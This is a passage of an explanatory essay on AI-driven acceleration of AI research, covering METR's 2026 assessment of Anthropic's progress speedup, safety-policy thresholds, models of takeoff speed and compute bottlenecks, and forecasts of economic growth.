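The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on internal Anthropic data and interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

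METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

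METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express. If so, software progress must have sped up by much more than total progress did. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency used to grow threefold. Efficiency then supplied about 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast, and twice as fast to make it 1.4 times as fast.

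METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up progress on such tasks first, because a computer can check the results. The speedup may not carry over to judgment or other skills that are hard to test.

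A doubled pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more chips or people, and AI companies have been moving large amounts of computing power into automated research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a share grows from 0.5% to 50%, for example, it can only double once more. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore be a one-time gain from this shift.

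The acceleration could also fade as AI uses up the improvements it is best at finding. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free only halves the total cost. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

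METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's finding.

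### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

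In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

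METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the exact date matters little. But Anthropic's earlier public statement that its pace had not yet doubled is out of date.

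### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic measures AI's share of its own model research with an automation index. The index divides the research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it and rates how much of it AI does. According to Naam, the data show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but completing no tasks with full autonomy. Anthropic publishes only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the index to measure capability in his model.

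The productivity gains reported in the company's surveys are much larger than the speedup in its progress. Employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that it makes them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If software progress is only about three times as fast, either employees overestimate the benefit or something other than their own work, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

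There is good reason to suspect overestimates. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Some of Anthropic's other measures don't depend on people judging their own productivity. The lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But AI may write longer code than people do, and more code doesn't necessarily lead to better models. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant to automating research,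 though choosing well between given options is easier than deciding what to study.

OpenAI's agents are still unreliable even on short research tasks. Naam reports that, without help, they completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, they would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, but this failure rate still helps explain why people have to supervise them.

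None of these figures measures r directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show how far one can replace the other. This experiment would be expensive, so the paper suggests a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead.

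## How fast could an AI takeoff be, and what would end it?

An AI takeoff could plausibly fit several years of AI progress into one, even if diminishing returns slow it from the start. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or a few tasks that AI can't do, could keep it much slower. Otherwise, the takeoff would probably stop accelerating when new generations of AI can't arrive any faster, and end when the remaining improvements become too hard to find. The wider economy would probably speed up later than AI, and by less.

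### How much progress could fit into a year?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the only thing slowing it were that new ideas get harder to find. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of AI efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is ten times as fast as today.

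A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high because it means that doubling the number of researchers raises their total output 2.6-fold. Researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, which would make output less than double. With the same r but a λ of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when a huge number of AI researchers start work. If full automation made progress eight times as fast at first, the first doubling would take 17 days instead of 4.5 months. The table uses λ = 1 and a fixed amount of computing power.

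| Total gain in efficiency | Time needed if r = 0.7 | Time needed if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17 days | 17 days |
| 128-fold | 11.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 1,024-fold | 2.5 years | 2.7 months |
| Millionfold | 51 years | 3.1 months |

If r is below 1, the acceleration can't last, but it can still produce a large jump in efficiency. At r = 0.7, progress returns to its old pace after seven doublings. By then, efficiency has risen 128-fold in less than a year, a gain that would have taken more than two and a half years at the old pace. The same chips could then run 128 times as many AI researchers.

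Davidson and Houlden combined an initial jump, a range of values for r and a ceiling on software in their 2025 study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that software could improve at least a millionfold before reaching its limits. They guess a chance of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

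Their "years of progress" include the usual growth in computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the 128-fold gain in the example equals only about 1.4 of their years. Their range for r is wide enough to cover both columns of the table, so the probabilities are informed guesses.

### Would experiments hold up AI research?

AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, and automation would increase the number of researchers far more than the computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, although the number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AIs capable of expert research would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands of human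 researchers, so each AI researcher would have thousands of times less computing power for experiments than a human researcher has now.

Whether this matters depends on how well extra labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing smaller and better experiments. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and adding labour alone eventually stops helping.

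*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies increased their computing power per employee in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other.

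Their first estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and self-sustaining acceleration would require only that r be greater than 1.

For their second estimate, they count experiments instead of computing power, assuming that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, so each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

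The estimates conflict because they measure the price of computing differently. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The price of a calculation fell relative to wages, so by that measure companies were moving towards the input that had become cheaper, which suggests that computing could replace labour. But the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose relative to wages, which suggests that companies spent more on computing because they couldn't do without it.

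The second estimate is especially hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes in their data, so the second estimate depends on how staff numbers changed, with no independent information about experiments. The first estimate also relies on this ratio, and both use partly guessed wages and staff counts that don't separate researchers from other employees.

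If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. With a shortage of experiments, as with a fixed research effort, the growth rate would fall but technology would keep improving.

More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments could remove it. If a test at a thousandth of full scale gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models to large ones, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works for new methods at ever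 larger scales.

### Tasks that AI can't do

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects similar bottlenecks throughout the economy. He calls them weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks that cost $10 each, and the company can't skip any of them. If AI makes one task free, the cost falls from $100 to $90, and the same money buys 11% more. Making five tasks free doubles output. Making nine free raises output tenfold, so the last four of those nine add much more than the first five. This is why Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

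The same arithmetic limits what AI can do for the economy if it excels in only one area. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If it became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, the country would be only about 2% richer.

Weak links do not prevent accelerating growth if automation is fast enough. Suppose a company has 100 equally expensive tasks and automates ten of them each year. Output grows 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. Growth accelerates even though the pace of automation is steady, because each group of ten tasks is a larger share of the remaining work than the group before it. If people have to do the last ten tasks forever, growth stops once output has reached ten times its original level.

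Davidson and colleagues' simulation supports this reply, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. AI companies will probably automate the easy tasks first, and METR's latest tests suggest that designing useful research is among the hard ones. The last few tasks matter most, and AI may therefore take them over more slowly than its pace so far would suggest.

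### How long does each generation take?

The equations behind r assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- Generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
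- The total improvement over all those generations has no limit.

Solomonoff's example, in which successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets both conditions and reaches infinity in four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to produce new chips, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year.

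Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for their total to stay finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the thousandth takes less than nine hours. But the first thousand together take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit.

Larger improvements in each generation can't make up for this. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months and squares the previous level, starting from 10. The level rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches 10¹⁶ after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date. Doubling times also shrink towards zero in this example, so the falling doubling time of METR's time horizons doesn't show that AI will reach infinity at a finite date.

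A minimum generation time would also slow the takeoff in the table with r = 1.4, where the twentieth doubling takes less than ten hours. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If efficiency gains help with research only when a new generation arrives every three months, efficiency rises about 6-fold in three months, 51-fold in six, 1,000-fold in nine and 59,000-fold in a year. It passes a millionfold between months 12 and 15, instead of in month 3. The delay matters to anyone trying to respond, but the takeoff is still extremely fast.

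Companies may be able to avoid some of the wait by training the same model further or finding ways to train new ones faster. Ord notes that some cycles already take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software around it, while others take months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He expects the shortest cycles to run out of improvements soon unless the model itself also gets better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress. Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, which would help fill that gap.

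### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord considers a path with two exponential phases quite plausible. On this path, AI improves exponentially while people do all the research. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations of AI falls from human to machine timescales, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When that time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. AI then approaches some limit on its abilities and levels off, as on an S-curve.

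If each generation of AI is 50% better than the last, AI improves 1.5-fold a year when a generation takes one year, and about 130-fold a year when it takes one month. A forecaster who watched growth speed up from the first rate to the second might fit a hyperbola and predict infinite growth, even though the acceleration was about to end.

This path depends on each generation improving AI by the same percentage. If each one added a fixed amount instead, progress at machine speed would be linear. In the example with r = 1.4 and three-month generations, each generation improves efficiency by a larger factor than the last, so growth keeps accelerating even though generation time is constant. Ord's result rules out infinite growth here, but it doesn't determine how fast the finite growth will be.

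The length of the machine-speed phase depends on how much room for improvement is left. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. They also think ideal algorithms could be far more than ten times as efficient as a human brain. Together, these estimates imply room for more than a millionfold improvement. If efficiency tripled every year, a millionfold improvement would take almost 13 years, or about 15 months at ten times that pace.

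The 100,000-fold gap is a guess, since it assumes that a future model of a certain size will match a person. Progress would also slow before software reached its physical limits. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how soon. If r falls below 1 after a tenfold improvement, the takeoff will look like the fizzling example, however distant those limits are.

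A shortage of data could end the takeoff in some fields before others. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Models can keep learning from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not help current AI systems in fields where answers can't be graded automatically. An AI system could therefore far exceed human ability in mathematics and still be mediocre at tasks that depend on judgment.

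### A century of technology in a decade

Faster progress in AI doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their calculation uses Jones's research equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so it includes steeply diminishing returns.

With those values, research effort that grows 4% a year makes technology improve 1.25% a year. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold. It then has to grow 40% a year to sustain that pace as new ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of a little over 600-fold.

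This is small compared with their AI projections. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total. That is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of technological progress. Diminishing returns alone would therefore have to be far steeper than they have been historically to prevent a century of progress in a decade.

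But the calculation treats thinking as the only input to research, and no amount of thinking can make a clinical trial show a drug's five-year effects in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design much better experiments, reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually build robots to run the rest. They also consider a more pessimistic equation, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Under that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology improve about 20% a year, which is still enough. They concede that the case is no longer clear if ideas also get harder to find.

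They also reply that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine or particle physics. This is reasonable if progress means new knowledge, but much less convincing if it means economic productivity, which is what their equation measures. If the economy has weak links, the slowest fields limit the benefits of the fastest, and even a century's worth of progress in mathematics might barely raise output.

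### Would the economy grow as fast as AI improves?

Several people at AI companies expect very fast economic growth. Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to prepare for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% now.

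They recommend first asking how rich a country will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

The table shows that growth of 4–5% would already be a huge change, and that a double-digit forecast implies an even bigger one. But it doesn't rule out faster growth, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from an economy that grows slowly. Moll and Imas agree that ordinary growth theory allows explosive growth. If machines can replace labour, the economy can keep adding machines without running short of workers.

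They doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions for this. By their account, sustained double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can produce, rather than on goods and services that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and someone can buy it.
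- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

If each condition had an independent 60% chance, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But they are probably not independent. An AI system that could automate research could also help automate many other jobs, so the chance of all five holding would be higher than 8%. The second condition is the hardest to get around, because it is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. As automated goods become cheap, people may spend most of their money on whatever is still scarce.

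Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a much safer claim than their baseline forecast, because they would win even if growth reached 12%, which would be closer to Amodei's forecast than to theirs.

Past automation also raised output gradually. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's estimate that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At three points a year, a machine that has just matched a person is about a third more productive than that person ten years later. On this view, much of the benefit comes from machines improving after they replace workers, not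 from the replacement itself. AI may improve much faster than older machines did, which would bring these gains sooner.

Forecasts from the weak-links model vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Even if weak links exist, growth forecasts still depend on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

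AI could be powerful and dangerous even while economic growth was slow. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of its dangers forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone with an AI system that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most of the economy still depended on human labour.
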